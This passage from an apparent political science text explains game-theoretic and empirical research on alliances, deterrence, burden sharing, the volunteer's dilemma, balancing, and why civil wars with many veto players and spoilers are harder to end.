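In the model, a possible ally first bargains with the patron's rival. The patron watches, decides whether to form an alliance, and then has its own dispute with the same rival. The patron doesn't know how much the possible ally cares about opposing that rival, so it doesn't know whether the ally would help.

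For example, if A and B are evenly matched and each would suffer losses of 0.1 in a war, they would normally settle on a share for B between 0.4 and 0.6. An alliance with C would bring B aid worth 0.05. If B is loyal, it would gain another 0.2 from what it and C could later get from A together. C will form the alliance only if B rejects A's offer and fights.

A loyal B expects 0.4 from the war and 0.25 from the alliance, 0.65 in total. A won't concede more than 0.6, so they fight. A disloyal B that cares only a fifth as much about the prize would gain nothing from the war after costs and only the 0.05 in aid, so it is better off accepting any share above a quarter. C can therefore tell the two apart by whether B fights.

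This war can happen even if A and B know everything about each other, can divide the prize as they like and can keep their promises. It happens because C, a bystander, doesn't know whether to trust B. This is still a problem of private information, but a model with only two actors can't include it. If C already trusted B, the alliance wouldn't depend on a war, and A and B could settle.

The same reasoning can make peace more likely when the third country is the patron's friend. Australia saw Japan as its main threat until 1950 and opposed Japan's recovery. In 1951 it accepted a generous peace treaty with Japan. Yoder and Cohen argue that it did so partly to show the United States that it would be a useful ally against communism.

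Their main example of a war is China's intervention in Korea. In 1949 Mao Zedong badly wanted an alliance with the Soviet Union, but Stalin doubted that Mao would stand up to the United States. Mao twice turned down requests from the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, to intervene. He changed his position after Stalin agreed in January 1950 to discuss an alliance. When Stalin later asked him for five or six divisions, Mao sent nine.

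The more usual explanation for China's entry into the war is that American troops were approaching its border. Yoder and Cohen accept that this mattered, but it can't explain why Mao approved the North Korean invasion, or why China refused all proposals for direct talks in its first eight months of fighting. The timing is a problem for their own explanation, however, because China and the Soviet Union signed their treaty in February 1950, months before the war began. Mao already had a formal alliance, so he could only have been fighting to make Stalin take it seriously and to get more aid, which did increase sharply afterwards.

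Countries may also fight to keep an ally. In July 1914 Austro-Hungarian leaders feared that if they hesitated over Serbia, Germany would see them as weak and might not support them in future. They wrote their ultimatum to Serbia so that Serbia would almost certainly reject it.

### Do defence pacts deter attacks?

In theory, alliances can prevent wars or cause them, and researchers have tried to find out which effect is larger. Most use lists of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They take pairs of states in each year and ask whether the first state was less likely to start a dispute if the second had allies.

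In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds separated alliances by what their members had promised. From 1816 to 1944, states whose allies had promised to defend them were less likely to become targets. States whose allies had promised to join an attack, or to stay neutral, were more likely to start disputes. According to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), Jesse Johnson and Ashley Leeds studied defence pacts around the world from 1816 to 2001 and found that members were attacked less often and were no more likely to attack others. This suggests that defence pacts don't generally embolden their members.

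Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, extended Leeds's categories to 2000 and found that the deterrent effect disappeared. Her result for offensive alliances was also no longer statistically significant once he removed the 215 most influential of the 69,730 observations. Many of those 215 were from the Second World War.

Benson then sorted alliances into narrower types, by their purpose and by what would oblige an ally to fight. The table shows how each type changed the chance of a dispute in a given year, compared with having no alliance.

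| What the allies promised | What Benson measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Support in any war, including one the ally starts | Ally starts a dispute | 249% higher |
| Support for one specific demand | Ally starts a dispute | No clear change |
| Defence against a threat, even if the ally strikes first | Ally becomes a target | 25% higher |
| Defence only if the enemy attacks | Ally becomes a target | 18% lower |
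| Defence with room to stay out | Ally becomes a target | No clear change |

The large percentage changes are relative to a low base rate. Without an alliance, the chance that one state would start a dispute with another in a given year was about 0.63 percent. A conditional defence promise lowered it to 0.52 percent, and a promise of support in any war raised it to 2.2 percent. The result for promises to support specific demands is weak evidence, because Benson had only 35 observations of them.

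Conditional promises gave the most protection to weak states allied with a great power. They reduced the chance of a violent attack on such a state by 39 percent, from 0.51 percent to 0.31 percent, but had no clear effect on disputes that stopped short of violence. One would expect this if enemies avoid attacks that would bring in the great power but keep up the pressure in other ways.

It is harder to say whether the broadest defence promises attract attacks. Britain's agreement with Poland was this broad, since it allowed either country to act against a serious threat before an attack. Britain signed it in August 1939, a week before Germany invaded. Benson acknowledges that states may make such promises because a war is already close, in which case the alliance didn't cause the danger.

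The same problem affects the sharpest dispute in this field. *Do Alliances Really Deter* (Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers, 2015) examined ten-year periods in which a state might form an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the number of conflicts before and after. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary, *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, new defensive alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars before 1945, and with fewer disputes but not fewer wars after 1945.

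Comparing the risk of attack before and after a state joins an alliance can make a useful alliance look harmful. A state might have a 1 percent chance of being attacked each year. If a new threat raises this to 4 percent and the state signs a defence pact that cuts it to 2 percent, an attack is twice as likely as before, even though the pact halved the risk. Kenwick and his colleagues tried to correct for this, but they accept that they didn't fully solve the problem and can't conclude that alliances cause conflict.

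Comparing states with and without alliances doesn't remove the problem either. It may even create the opposite one, because a patron that fears entrapment will prefer partners that are unlikely to need help, and those states would have had fewer disputes anyway. In their reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) report that defence pacts still seem to deter conflict under many of the changes their critics made, and they reject the changes that reverse the result.

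Both sides of this debate could be partly right. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to identify which cases can show either effect, and concludes that both sides included cases they should have left out. A new analysis of both datasets suggests that alliances deter when the opposing countries have a recent history of conflict or alliances with each other, and provoke only when they don't. A plausible reason is that an old enemy already expects hostility, while a country that had no quarrel with the allies may learn from their pact that they see it as a threat.

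An alliance that fails to deter a dispute may still affect whether the dispute escalates. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* studied disputes that had already broken out against members of defensive alliances. It reports that less reliable alliances deter fewer disputes, but that the disputes they fail to deter are less likely to escalate. In the earlier example, too, a B that couldn't count on C backed down when A refused its demand. So a patron that makes its promise more reliable may face fewer disputes, but those that still occur may be more likely to escalate.

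### How often do allies keep their promises?

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) checked the terms of alliance treaties and found that allies kept their promises about 75 percent of the time. The standard estimate had long been that allies joined each other's wars only about 25 percent of the time, which would make most alliances nearly worthless. But many treaties apply only to particular enemies or circumstances, and an ally that stays out of a war the treaty doesn't cover hasn't broken its promise.

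Later estimates are lower. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) puts the figure at 50 percent for 1816 to 2003. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, which uses newer data covering two centuries, puts it at about two-thirds. Both find that alliances were markedly less reliable after the Second World War than before it. This is especially true of alliances with many members, but a small number of closely related cases accounts for much of the difference.

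With so few cases, the results depend heavily on the counting rules. One study found that the United States had not kept any of its alliance commitments in war since 1945. In a 2023 report, FFI, a Norwegian defence research institute, questioned the method behind such low figures.

Even a perfect count of how often allies keep their promises in war would probably make alliances look less reliable than they are, if attackers prefer targets whose allies are unlikely to help, as Gartner and Siverson argue. For example, if 80 of 100 alliances would hold in a war, but enemies test 10 of the 20 unreliable ones and only 5 of the 80 reliable ones, allies will keep their promises in 5 of 15 wars, or a third.

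Some alliances are easy to honor because they require little of their members. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds studied treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that alliances among democracies were more likely to require members to consult in a crisis instead of committing them to fight. They argue that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking a promise, so they avoid making ones they might not keep. Other researchers, in a summary published by the University of California's IGCC, say that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to back out, not on whether a country is a democracy.

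Evidence of entrapment is scarcer than evidence of abandonment. Defense Priorities, an institute that campaigns for a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that American protection draws the United States into wars and lets its allies act like "reckless drivers". In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley found only five cases since 1945 in which allies seemed to have pulled the United States into a conflict: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He argues that the United States had other reasons to act even in these cases.

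Beckley thinks entrapment is rare because the United States protects itself. It writes loopholes into its treaties, avoids commitments that become too burdensome, restrains its allies, and has so many of them that their demands often conflict. These protections make allies fear abandonment, so entrapment is rare partly because the United States was willing to cause that fear. A patron with fewer alternatives can't refuse an ally so easily. In 1914 Germany feared losing Austria-Hungary, the only great power it could rely on.

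## Why might nobody stop an actor that is growing too strong?

Allies can let each other down without breaking a promise, by leaving most of the work to their partners. Actors with a common enemy but no treaty can do the same. Suppose A will soon be strong enough to dominate B, C and D. If B resists, it takes the losses and the risk, but C and D are just as safe as if they had fought. They may even gain from B's exhaustion. Each would therefore rather leave the resistance to another, which political scientists call buck-passing.

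### Why the largest ally pays the most

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated an alliance's defence as a public good, which protects every member no matter who pays for it. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that differ only in size.

Suppose a unit of defence costs 4.5. Big Atlantis values the first unit at 12 and each further unit at 2 less than the one before. Little Atlantis is half the size and values every unit half as much. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy four units and Little Atlantis two. Once they are allies, each unit protects both countries. Big Atlantis still buys four, and Little Atlantis buys none because a fifth unit is worth only 2 to it. Little Atlantis therefore gets a third of the total benefit without paying. The alliance also has too little defence. A fifth unit would be worth 6 to the two countries together,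 but neither will pay for it alone.

In practice the split is less extreme, because a country that gets free defence can spend some of the money it saves on more defence. The larger ally still can't easily threaten to leave the smaller one undefended, because the larger ally would also suffer if the enemy took its partner.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on the 14 members of NATO that had armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The correlation between a country's rank in economic size and its rank in defence spending was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal, the main exception, had one of the smallest economies but spent 7.7 percent, partly to suppress an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

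Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, reports that this pattern had ended by the 1970s, when economic size no longer predicted contributions. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries with defence partners spend less mainly because cooperation lets them produce security more cheaply, so low spending doesn't prove free riding.

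Free riding also depends on how serious the danger is and how much the allies trust each other. Britain didn't cut its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces joined the fight. Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that countries in an all-out war want all the defence they can get. They add that allies who suspect each other may keep larger forces, because each also wants an army for its own protection. *External threat, internal rivalry, and alliance formation* presents a formal model in which rivalry between allies also reduces free riding, and the weaker ally commits a larger share of its resources than the stronger one.

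### The volunteer's dilemma

When no ally is much larger than the rest, it is less clear who will act. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group in which one volunteer is enough to protect everyone. The members decide at the same time whether to act. If at least one does, every member gains 1, but each member who acts also loses a smaller amount, say 0.3.

An actor that volunteers gets 0.7 for certain. If it waits, it gets 1 if someone else volunteers and nothing if nobody does. If n identical actors can't coordinate, the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is one where each decides at random whether to volunteer. Let q be the probability that any one actor waits. An actor that waits gets 1 unless the other n − 1 also wait, so its expected payoff is 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium this must equal the 0.7 from volunteering, so qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.3. The probability that nobody volunteers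 is qⁿ, or 0.3 raised to the power n/(n − 1).

| Number of actors | Chance that a given actor acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | Close to 30% |

A single threatened actor would always defend itself, but each additional actor that could stop the threat makes it more likely that nobody will. The chance to free-ride doesn't benefit anyone on average, because each actor's expected payoff is still only 0.7, the same as if it had always volunteered.

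Someone is more likely to respond when the danger is greater. If the benefit of stopping A doubles while the cost stays the same, the chance that none of five actors responds falls from 22 to 9 percent. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes, counterintuitively, that a group may do better if inaction would cause more damage.

Experiments only partly support the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, when the theory predicts it should rise. They explain this with a model in which people's choices are partly random. In a large group, a small increase in each person's chance of volunteering makes it much less likely that nobody does. If each of ten people volunteered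 20 percent of the time instead of 13, the chance that nobody volunteered would fall from about 25 percent to 11 percent.

Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to all but one member of each group and let the others volunteer to give up a small sum so that the unlucky member would be paid too. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, about 22 percent seemed eager to be the volunteer, and 21 percent wouldn't help even if nobody else could. When it cost $4, the eager share fell to 15 percent and the unwilling share rose to 40 percent. Governments considering a war stand to lose far more, so the $4 results are probably the better guide to their behaviour, if either is.

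### Leaders and minimum numbers

The formula assumes that the actors are equal, can't communicate and need only one volunteer. If they can agree that B should act, B has a reason to do so, because it knows the others won't. Choosing B is hard, since each actor wants to persuade the others that it is too weak or too poor to act. A much stronger actor solves this problem if everyone expects it to lead, but its partners then have less reason to help. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a coalition of states defending a status quo. In the model, when the leading power has more to gain from fighting, the coalition deters better and the other members free ride more.

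Stopping A may also take more than one actor. Suppose any two of five can stop A together, and each actor that tries loses 0.3 even if the attempt fails. In the best equilibrium where all five behave alike, each acts about 45 percent of the time, and they fail to stop A about 26 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 22 percent when one actor is enough. But needing two actors also creates an equilibrium in which nobody acts, because an actor that moves alone loses 0.3 and achieves nothing.

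Cooperation can also be easier when every member's help is needed. If B and C agree to resist together and nobody else will join, neither can free ride, because each gets 0.7 by keeping the agreement and nothing by abandoning it. If all five agree to resist when two would be enough, each can drop out and rely on the rest. So a coalition with no members to spare may hold together better than a larger one, though it will fail if its members have underestimated A.

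### Preventive war when several actors could start it

In the earlier example of preventive war, A's rise threatened only B. Now suppose it threatens B, C and D equally. Each will lose 0.5 if A becomes dominant. Any one of them can stop A this year, but would lose 0.3 by doing so.

If only B were in danger, it would attack. With three possible attackers, the loss from attacking is 60 percent of what each would gain by stopping A, so the formula gives a 46 percent chance that nobody attacks. The three would then lose a total of 1.5, because none of them would accept the loss of 0.3 from attacking.

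Delay makes the problem harder. If stopping A costs 0.6 next year, no actor will do it alone. The three could still split the cost at 0.2 each, but they would need an agreement, and A can try to prevent one by offering each of them a separate deal. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), note that aggressors often seek such deals to isolate their opponents and defeat them one at a time.

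They also argue that actors would never need to band together against a rising power if it could bind itself not to harm them later. For example, they think Southeast Asian states would have little reason to oppose China if it could irrevocably give up its claims in the South China Sea. On this view, resistance to a rising power always comes from a commitment problem.

Buck-passing can also prevent an unnecessary war, since A might never have used its power against anyone. For the same reason, even an actor with nobody to rely on may prefer to wait. Suppose B would lose 0.3 by resisting now or 0.45 by resisting next year, when it will know whether A is hostile. If there is a one-half chance that A is hostile, B loses 0.225 on average by waiting, because it will resist only if A is hostile. That is less than the 0.3 it would lose by resisting now.

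Savic and Shirkey conclude that states are more likely to delay in this way than to pass the buck. The two are hard to tell apart because in both cases a threatened state does nothing for a while. They also find that uncertainty about a rising state's strength causes more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions. One reason may be that B can safely wait only if it knows how strong A will be when it stops waiting.

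### Resist, join or wait

Balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to balance against any state that threatens to dominate them. But they may instead bandwagon with it, for protection or a share of the spoils. They can also do nothing and hope the danger passes, which Savic and Shirkey call hiding.

Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) explains why it matters for policy whether states balance against a rising power or bandwagon with it. If most states balance, an aggressor creates its own opposition, and a cautious power can limit its commitments to the places it cares about most. If most states bandwagon, a small defeat can set off a chain of others. The American official Dean Acheson reasoned this way in 1947 when he warned the cabinet about the consequences of losing Greece.

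Formal models don't support a simple rule. Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), argues that many common claims about how states act under threat fail when modeled carefully. An example in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* shows how much depends on the details. State A has 9 units of power, B has 6 and C has 3. If C helps A defeat B and they divide B's power, A ends up with 13 and C with 5. If C instead helps B defeat A, B ends up with 12 and C with 6. C therefore seems to do better by joining B against A, the strongest state.

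This comparison ignores the chance of losing. Suppose that a coalition's chance of winning equals its share of the total power, and that the losers get nothing. A and C would defeat B two times in three, while B and C would defeat A only half the time. C then expects about 3.3 units from siding with A and 3 from opposing it. B expects 6 from joining C against A and about 5.8 from joining A against C. B therefore wants to balance against A, but C would rather side with A. C might still refuse if it looked further ahead, because A would have 13 units after winning and could easily turn on C.

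A coalition may also be weaker than its members' combined strength suggests. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues that a coalition's real power depends on how much effort each member makes, and that free riding and competition between members can reduce that power.

Geography gives a state further reasons not to balance against a rising power. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that great powers fear both their neighbours and any state that might dominate the whole system. Suppose distant France might dominate, and Austria also has a hostile neighbour, Prussia. If Austria sends its army against France, it has fewer troops to face Prussia, and Prussia may ally with France. Siding with France would protect Austria from Prussia but make French domination more likely. An island power worries less about its neighbours, because they need a large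 navy to reach it.

### Coalitions that keep every member alive

Balancing can be in an actor's own interest. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that three states of roughly equal strength should be able to live in peace. If A conquered B, C would have no way to match A's strength, so C has to help B to protect itself. With only three states, C can see that nobody else will help B.

In an earlier example, actors A, B and C, with powers of 5, 4 and 3, were all safe because the weaker member of any pair feared the stronger. If the winners of a war can divide the loser's power, B will help A attack C as long as A ends up with no more than 6, half of the total. C can give A the same total without a war by handing over one unit. A then has half of the total and B and C together have the other half, so neither B nor C can let the other be defeated.

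This protection extends only to states that others may need in order to win. If three states have a power of 4 each and a fourth has 1, any two of the larger states can overpower the other two, so the smallest never affects who wins. In the theory that Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose developed in the 1980s, such a state has no guarantee of survival. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves from 1772 to 1795, which shows that a balance among great powers can coexist with the destruction of a weaker state.

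The members of a coalition may also defeat their enemy and then fight each other. In *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2021), Phillips and Wolford report that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. Such wars were more likely when power shifted between former partners, but only if the defeated side wasn't too powerful, because a dangerous enemy gave the winners a reason to stay together. An actor deciding whether to resist A may therefore have to worry about its partners most if the resistance succeeds completely.

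Expected changes in power can also lead states to form or end alliances before any war, even if the present balance of power hasn't changed. *Alliance Dynamics in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Krainin and Schub, 2021) explains why, using a model of three countries.

### Does balancing happen in practice?

European history is the usual evidence for balance-of-power theory. Layne describes it as a seemingly ironclad rule that since about 1500 other great powers have always combined against a would-be dominant state and defeated it. Napoleon's defeat in 1814 fits this rule, but the years before it show how long each state may put off balancing. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805 while France defeated Austria and Russia, and France crushed Prussia the following year. Russia then became Napoleon's ally, and in 1812 both Prussia and Austria sent troops to help him invade Russia. They turned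 against him only after that invasion had destroyed most of his army.

Frendem tested his theory on European great powers from 1683 to 1913 and reports that it predicts their choices well. But those choices all come from one region, and many belong to the same few struggles.

The evidence for balancing is weaker in other parts of the world. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) studied eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another and unified the country in 221 BC. The rivals had sometimes formed coalitions, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals. No lasting coalition stopped Rome from dominating the Mediterranean either.

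The number of great powers might matter too, but there are few cases to compare. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Dylan Motin argues that systems of three great powers have been unusually violent, contrary to Wagner's view that they should be peaceful. One reason he gives is that any two can destroy the third. He also finds that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. His evidence comes from three periods, one in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in China before AD 600. Other factors could have caused the violence, and the surviving records are so thin that he could count only the largest wars.

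The 1930s are the standard example of buck-passing. Britain hoped that France would do most of the fighting on land, France wanted a firm British commitment before it confronted Germany, and the Soviet Union made its own deal with Hitler in 1939. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that states with several possible partners pass the buck when they think defence is easier than attack. If A would need years to defeat B, C can let B fight and still have time to act, but if C thinks a quick attack could destroy B, it has to help at once. After the trench warfare of the First World War, British and French leaders expected defence to hold, and leaving more to others was safe as long as they were right.

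Savic and Shirkey see the British and French failure to stop Germany more as delay. Britain was rearming, and waiting would help if its forces grew faster than Germany's. The smaller states to the east mostly tried to stay out of the conflict or sided with Germany. Poland and Hungary took territory from Czechoslovakia in 1938 while Germany was breaking it up, and Germany invaded Poland less than a year later.

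The 1930s can support several theories, because a government may delay for more than one reason. Scholars also disagree about how many great powers there were. Schweller treats the late 1930s as a contest among Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, while Motin also counts France, because the German army had no obvious advantage over the French one before the war. The historical record also leaves out any state that never tried to dominate its rivals because it expected them to unite against it, just as it leaves out wars that outsiders prevented.

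## Why are wars with more parties harder to end?

Ending a war can require the consent of every party able to continue it alone. Political scientists call such a party a veto player. In a civil war, for example, a single armed group can keep fighting after all the others have agreed to stop. A war between a government and one rebel group has two veto players, and other wars have many more.

Some civil wars end within days and others last for decades. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, Cunningham (2006) argues that the number of veto players explains much of the difference, because each additional one makes bargaining harder in several ways.

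### What each added party changes

A new veto player can rule out deals that the others would accept. Suppose a government and a rebel group are fighting over how much self-rule a region should have, from 0 for none to 1 for independence. The government will accept anything up to 0.6 and the rebels anything from 0.4, so both would accept any deal between 0.4 and 0.6. If a second rebel group insists on at least 0.55, only deals between 0.55 and 0.6 remain. If an armed minority in the region also fears rule by the rebels and won't accept more than 0.5, no deal is acceptable to all four.

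A group willing to accept anything from 0.3 to 0.7 would have changed nothing, so the effect depends on how far the newcomer's aims differ from everyone else's. As in Gallop's model, the effect also depends on the same policy applying to all the parties.

Parties to a war normally learn from fighting who is stronger, which helps them agree, but they learn less when one of them faces several enemies at once. Suppose a rebel group thinks the army is equally likely to be weak or strong. The rebels would win a battle with probability 0.8 against a weak army and 0.2 against a strong one, so after one victory they can be 80 percent sure that the army is weak. Now suppose the army's best units are away fighting someone else half of the time, and the rebels win with probability 0.8 when those units are away, even if the army is strong. After one victory, the rebels can be only about 62 percent sure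 that the army is weak.

When a deal needs every party's signature, each party also has a reason to hold out for better terms, and in a civil war people die while the parties hold out. Negotiating as a bloc could simplify the talks, but Cunningham thinks rebel groups usually can't do this because their alliances shift from issue to issue. For example, two groups may agree about the future of the army but split over land, where one of them sides with a third group.

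Cunningham compares Rwanda and Burundi, two neighbours with similar ethnic divisions. In Rwanda the government fought one rebel group from 1990. The two sides started talks early, learned from the battlefield how much each would have to concede, and signed an agreement in 1993 that could have ended the war. In Burundi, where the government faced several rebel groups, the war went on for years before negotiations began. Nineteen parties signed an agreement in August 2000, but the two strongest rebel groups stayed out. It took about a decade of talks before every significant group had stopped fighting.

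Within a year of Rwanda's agreement, extremists in and around the government organised a genocide, and the war resumed. This complicates the comparison, because counting two veto players treats the Rwandan government as a single actor, even though some of its most powerful members never accepted the deal.

### How much longer the wars last

To test his argument, Cunningham counted a group as a veto player only if it had its own aims, enough cohesion to act as a unit, and the military strength to keep fighting alone. He uses this definition in *Testing the effect of veto players on duration*, a chapter of his later book *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, which covers more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War.

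Cunningham reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. The difference in their chances of ending in a given year is smaller. For example, if 10 percent of wars with two veto players lasted thirteen years, nearly 40 percent of those with four would. If a war's chance of ending were the same every year, that chance would be about 16 percent with two veto players and 7 percent with four.

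Part of the reason may be arithmetic. A civil war ends only when the last group stops fighting, so a war with more groups would tend to last longer even if the groups had no effect on one another. But Cunningham also found that each group fights for longer when the war has other veto players, which arithmetic can't explain.

Long wars may produce more veto players, because rebel groups have more time to split and new ones have more time to form. This is harder to rule out. Cunningham's 2006 study helps by using monthly data, which show how many groups were fighting at each point. But a war that is hard to settle for some other reason, such as a weak state, may both last longer and attract more groups.

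Foreign states can be veto players too. Cunningham (2010), in *Blocking Resolution*, found that outside states that intervened in civil wars to pursue goals of their own made those wars substantially longer, and that this effect was much larger than that of intervention in general. He argues that such a state has less reason to negotiate than local rebels, because it suffers less from the war and expects to gain less from a settlement.

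The strength of the groups matters as well as their number. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *It Takes Two*, examined each pairing of a government and a rebel group separately. They argue that strong rebels tend to bring short wars and win concessions, while weak rebels in remote areas can fight on for years without winning anything, because the government can't reach them to defeat them. Their data support many of these expectations. Yet Cunningham's book found some support for the opposite idea, that wars last longer when they include stronger veto players. Perhaps a strong group can force a quick deal when it is the only one, but makes a deal harder to reach when the government has to satisfy other groups as well.

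Divisions also matter before a war starts. *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham, 2013) found that civil war was much more likely when a movement seeking self-determination was divided. A government that makes a concession to one faction can't be sure that the others will stay peaceful.

### Spoilers

A group that fails to block a deal during the talks may still try to destroy it afterwards. A spoiler is a party that uses force to wreck a peace agreement, usually one between others. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 1997) sorts spoilers by what they want. Limited spoilers have a specific goal, such as recognition or physical security. Total spoilers want all the power and won't compromise. Greedy spoilers want more when they would lose little by fighting and less when they would lose a lot.

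The right response depends on the type of spoiler. Mediators can offer a limited spoiler what it lacks, but they need to set clear limits or it will keep finding new grievances and demanding concessions for them. They can bring a greedy spoiler into the agreement if the war is now doing it enough harm. No agreement can accommodate a total spoiler, so the other parties have to defeat it or make it irrelevant.

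A chapter in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) also distinguishes spoilers outside an agreement from those that sign it and then cheat. It separates cases where the problem lies with one leader, which a change of leader can solve, from cases where it lies with the whole movement. When there are several spoilers, a concession to one can encourage another to ask for the same.

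Stedman thinks that whether spoilers succeed depends largely on what international peacemakers do. He warns that peacemakers often misjudge a party because they have already committed themselves to it or because their procedures assume its good faith.

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major replied in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007) that a party's opportunities matter more than its type. They argued that parties wreck agreements when they are strong enough to gain by it, and that a group that looks greedy one year may look moderate the next because it has lost its weapons or foreign backers. If so, peacemakers should worry less about a leader's character and more about which parties still have an army.

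In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi went back to war in 1992 after coming second in an election, while he still had much of his army. His movement made peace in 2002, within weeks of his death in battle. Stedman's supporters could attribute the peace to the death of a leader who would never have shared power. Greenhill and Major would stress that the government had also come close to destroying Savimbi's forces by then.

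### How a weak group can break a peace

Extremists can destroy a peace process even when they are far too weak to defeat anyone. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) explains this with a game-theoretic model in which the moderates on each side are unsure whether they can trust each other. An attack can make them doubtful enough to abandon the process.

Suppose a government is negotiating with moderate rebels. It will gain 2 from an agreement if they intend to keep it and lose 3 if they don't, so it needs to be more than 60 percent sure that they do. It is now 70 percent sure. If the moderates are sincere, they will try to stop extremist attacks, and an attack will get through with probability 0.2. If they are insincere, they won't try very hard, and the probability is 0.8. If an attack gets through, the government's confidence drops to about 37 percent and it breaks off the talks.

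The same bomb does less damage to the talks if everyone knows that the moderates are weak. If an attack would get through with probability 0.7 even when the moderates did their best to stop it, the government's confidence in them falls only to about 67 percent, and the talks continue. Trust also helps, because a government that was 90 percent sure it could trust strong moderates would still be 69 percent sure after the bomb.

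We should therefore expect extremists to attack when the moderates look able to stop them and the government's trust is limited. Kydd and Walter see this pattern in the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s. Hamas, which opposed the talks, detonated only two bombs between October 1994 and February 1996. For most of that time, Israelis saw the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, as weak, and the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, trusted him. An Israeli opponent of the talks killed Rabin in November 1995. In January 1996 Arafat won an election convincingly, which made Israelis more inclined to think he could control Hamas. The bombings resumed the following month, and in May Israeli voters narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the agreements.

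The timing has another possible explanation. Israel had killed Hamas's chief bomb-maker in early January, and Hamas presented the new attacks as revenge.

In later work, Kydd and Walter say that spoilers try to convince the enemy that the moderates are both weak and untrustworthy. In the example, weakness protected the moderates by giving them an excuse. But weakness could also end the talks, because a government may see little point in making concessions to a partner that can't deliver peace.

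### Can a partial peace hold?

Many scholars have recommended bringing everyone with an army into the agreement, which seems wise if excluded groups can do this much damage. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, doubted that leaving a group out makes the others more likely to break the agreement. A government and a rebel group that sign without a third group know that it will probably fight on, so they must have already taken its attacks into account, and the attacks shouldn't change their minds.

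She tested this on 82 peace agreements from 40 internal conflicts after the Cold War. For each agreement, she checked whether fighting killed at least 25 people in any later year up to 2004, and who fought. In conflicts with several rebel groups, leaving one out of the agreement raised the risk of renewed fighting by 84 percent. The excluded groups seem to account for this increase, because their exclusion had no significant effect on whether the signatories fought each other. A group that hadn't signed was about twice as likely to fight as one that had. Under partial agreements, signatories could expect about six years of peace, and the groups left out about a year and a half.

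The Philippine government, for example, made peace with the Moro National Liberation Front in 1996. The agreement held even though two other groups, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front and Abu Sayyaf, kept fighting. In Colombia, a rebel group called the EPL signed an agreement in 1991 and stayed below Nilsson's threshold for armed conflict until 2004, while two larger groups fought throughout.

Nilsson's results rest on about thirty cases in which signatories went back to war. Her best estimate is that violence by excluded groups raises the risk of this by only 5 percent, but the usual margin of error runs from less than half the normal risk to more than double. The effect could therefore be large even though it isn't statistically significant. The data also leave out agreements that nobody signed. Much of the harm from Kydd and Walter's mechanism comes before signing, because two parties who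 expect a third to destroy their deal may give up before they reach one. Nilsson acknowledges that some agreements never come about for this reason.

Groups that don't exist when a settlement is signed can also threaten it. *Peace for our time* points out that splinter factions may later turn on their former comrades and new rebel movements may appear. In the Philippines, for example, a faction of the Moro National Liberation Front returned to war. *Peace building and spoilers* argues that outsiders can encourage spoiling by imposing a peace process or designing it badly, though the presence of spoilers doesn't mean that the process will fail.

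A partial agreement seems worthwhile when the parties can't reach a complete one, because it takes some fighters out of the war and leaves the government fewer parties to satisfy later. Groups that don't sign may hold out for better terms than the first signatories got, but the government can then concentrate its forces on them.

### Partners who have to agree with each other

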